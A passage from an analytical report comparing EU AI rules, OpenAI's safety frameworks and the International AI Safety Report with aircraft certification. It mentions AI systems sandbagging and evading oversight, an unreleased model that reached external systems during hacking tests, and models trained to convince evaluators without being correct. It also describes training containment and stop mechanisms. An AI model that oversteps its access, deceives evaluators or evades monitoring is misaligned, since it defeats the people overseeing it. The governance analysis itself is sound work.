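The newer agent tries a tenth as often but is 90 times as likely to break in. An assessor who measured only propensity would prefer the newer agent. Removing the connection would bring both figures close to zero, as long as the agent could not get around the restriction.

The Code lists unreliability and invented information only as possible sources of systemic risk. The developer of a model that often miscalculates customers' bills could still comply with the Code, as long as the errors could not cause harm on a much larger scale. The Code has no general requirement that developers show that a model does its job, as aircraft applicants must for safety-related equipment.

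Its nearest equivalent to a statement of intended function is the model specification, in which the developer sets out the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, and which topics it should refuse to help with. The developer must also describe how people use the model and are likely to use it. An assessor could check the model's refusals against the specification, but the developer need not list the tasks that the model does well enough for people to rely on.

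### Evaluations and acceptance under the Code

The Code separates capability from malfunction more clearly in its testing requirements. The developer must test both what the model can do at its best and how well its safeguards hold up under attack. It must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules, how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Because OpenAI's safeguards were switched off in the British institute's cyber range test, that test would provide evidence only about the model's abilities.

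To measure those abilities, testers must be at least as good at getting results from the model as the people likely to misuse it. They need adequate access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the European Commission considers 20 working days a suitable minimum for most risks. They must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Independent evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified.

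The developer then estimates how probable and severe each risk is, as an aircraft applicant does for a failure condition, but may express the estimate in words such as "unlikely" and "high". It also sets its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The developer adds a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people may get around. It may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

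Signatories also have to repeat the assessment when a model's capabilities, tools or uses change materially. If the change is deliberate, they must finish the assessment before releasing it. A similar duty might have led Boeing to reassess MCAS properly when it extended the function to low speeds. A developer can skip some of the assessment by showing that a new model is similarly safe to an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and it must have no known differences that could materially raise it. The aircraft rules also give credit for similarity. The danger under both sets of rules is that a developer fails to recognise a system as new, as Boeing's engineers did with MCAS.

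Deadlines for reporting serious incidents depend on the incident's effect. Developers normally have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The deadline is the same whether a criminal misused the model or the model malfunctioned, so the developer doesn't have to determine which happened before reporting.

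### OpenAI's frameworks and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European Code and a Californian law on advanced AI. It supplements the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

The newer framework covers the same four risks as the Code. It concerns severe harm, such as an incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. For cyberattacks, OpenAI defines three tiers:

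- **Tier 1:** the model gives help comparable to public sources, or technical assistance with known methods of attack.
- **Tier 2:** it removes obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a larger scale, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.
- **Tier 3:** without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

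OpenAI treats the results of a single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because OpenAI could not rule out that it had. Erring in this direction is sensible. OpenAI has no comparable tiers for manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may address better than testing before release.

The tiers for loss of control also mainly describe what a model can do. A Tier 2 model can match an expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection. Two models could therefore be in the same tier even if one cheats far more often than the other. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. A measure of how often a model oversteps its limits would be a useful addition.

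In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to be rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. A model qualifies if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A model can meet this definition without malfunctioning or harming anyone.

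The rating works like a development assurance level in some ways, because it requires more protection where the consequences could be worse. But software receives level A because of the harm a malfunction could cause. Astra received its rating because someone could misuse it to cause harm even when it works well, so making it more reliable would not lower the rating.

### Safeguards from training to release

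In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal hacking tests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards at three stages.

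| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep the model in an isolated environment |
| Use by OpenAI's own staff | Test the model's alignment and monitor its behaviour closely |
| Release to customers | Protect against misuse and misalignment on a large scale |

A model must pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that training takes place without an internet connection and stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the total delay depends on how quickly somebody notices a problem.

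The aircraft equipment rules have no equivalent of these controls on training. Unlike an unfinished autopilot on a test bench, an unfinished model with a network connection can cause harm outside the building where it is being developed, long before anyone considers releasing it.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledged that month that it would be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. By November, it had introduced safety cases.

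The usefulness of a safety case depends on how well its claim can be tested. For example, engineers can test the claim that a model cannot reach the internet during training by attacking the barriers meant to prevent it. The broader claim that the model is safe would be as hard to assess as the claim that a display enhances situation awareness.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company may consult outside experts, but it makes the decision itself.

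### Loss of control as a malfunction

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, is a scientific assessment for governments and imposes no duties. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories.

| Category | Meaning | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People deliberately use AI to cause harm | Fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons |
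| Malfunctions | AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways | Unreliability, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Widespread use of AI harms society or the economy | Job losses, threats to human autonomy |

The international experts use "systemic risk" differently from EU law. Large-scale cyberattacks are a systemic risk under the Code, but the experts classify them as malicious use.

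Harm from capable behaviour falls into more than one category. If a model helps a thief break into a network, the harm counts as malicious use. If a model does office work so well that employers hire fewer people, the harm counts as a systemic risk, although nobody has misused the model and it has not malfunctioned.

Unreliability fits easily under malfunctions. In one study the experts cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Loss of control fits less well, because only one of the three factors that the experts say would allow it resembles a malfunction. Those factors are that the system has the necessary capabilities, that it tends to use them in harmful ways, and that people deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do harm. The harmful tendency is the one that resembles a malfunction, and even a system that performs competently can have it.

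Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate but had learned the wrong goal. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but the answers were not correct more often. The feedback was a poor proxy for what the researchers wanted, much as a load of 6,300 kilograms on each landing gear was a poor proxy for whether the aircraft had landed.

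In the FAA's terms, the problem in both experiments is closer to an error in requirements or development than to a failure. But errors can cause failure conditions, so an aviation analyst could still include such cases in a failure analysis. The experts' placement of loss of control is therefore defensible, and they say that their categories overlap.

The placement could still mislead a government that treats loss of control mainly as a reliability problem. It might expect the risk to fall as models make fewer mistakes. But the capabilities the experts consider relevant include carrying out long plans and evading oversight, and a model with the wrong goal would be more dangerous if it failed at these less often. A person could also deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control, which would be malicious use. The Code handles this better because it treats loss of control as a separate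 risk whose possible sources include capabilities, propensities and conditions of use.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) concentrates instead on factors outside the model, including the deployment context, because researchers still understand capabilities and propensities poorly. It defines deployment context as the system's intended use and specific environment, which is close to an intended function with an operational design domain. Companies can control these conditions now, without first establishing a model's goals.

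The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses evidence published before December 2025, so some of its judgements about capability are out of date. It describes agents as unable to work independently for long periods, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since worked unaided for many hours to break into the British institute's hardest range.

### The arrangements compared

The table includes the aircraft rules as a reference.

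| Arrangement | Stated function required | Covers harm from capable behaviour | Covers unreliability | Who judges acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, as the intended purpose | Yes, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | Yes | Usually the provider; an outside body for some systems |
| Code of Practice | No, but a specification of behaviour and a description of expected uses | Yes, for systemic risks | Only as a source of systemic risk | The developer; the AI Office can enforce the Act |
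| OpenAI's frameworks | No | Yes, through capability thresholds | Not in general | OpenAI |
| International AI Safety Report | No | Yes, under malicious use and systemic risks | Yes, under malfunctions | Nobody; it informs governments |
| Aircraft rules | Yes | Partly, through rules on pilots' tasks and particular systems | Yes | The aviation authority, before the aircraft enters service |

The high-risk rules match the aircraft rules most closely, but go further in addressing harm from the intended use. The Code and OpenAI's frameworks are more like the aircraft failure analysis. They start with unwanted effects, are based on severity and likelihood, and require more protection where the possible harm is greater. But the aircraft rules contain nothing like a search for everything a product can do, or a test to catch a product that hides its abilities.

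Neither set of European rules requires anyone to show that a bug-fixing agent does its job, because its use is not high-risk and wrong charges on customers' bills are not a systemic risk. Contracts and consumer law may be enough for billing errors. This gap would matter more for agents that can delete many companies' data, because a serious but local loss may be too small to count as systemic.

The other large difference is that an aviation authority sets the probability limits and approves the design before anyone sells it, while under the Code the developer sets the risk tiers and judges whether its own model is acceptable. The developer must give the AI Office its report by the time of release, or sometimes up to 15 working days later if it supplies an interim report. The Office can enforce the Act but does not issue anything like a type certificate.

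Aviation authorities also delegate a great deal to manufacturers, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, so the size of the supervising office matters in both fields. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the Code for 5 to 15 developers, which would allow at least six specialists for each. But they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. With 300 models, each specialist would have to cover three and would have little time to do more than read what the developers had written.
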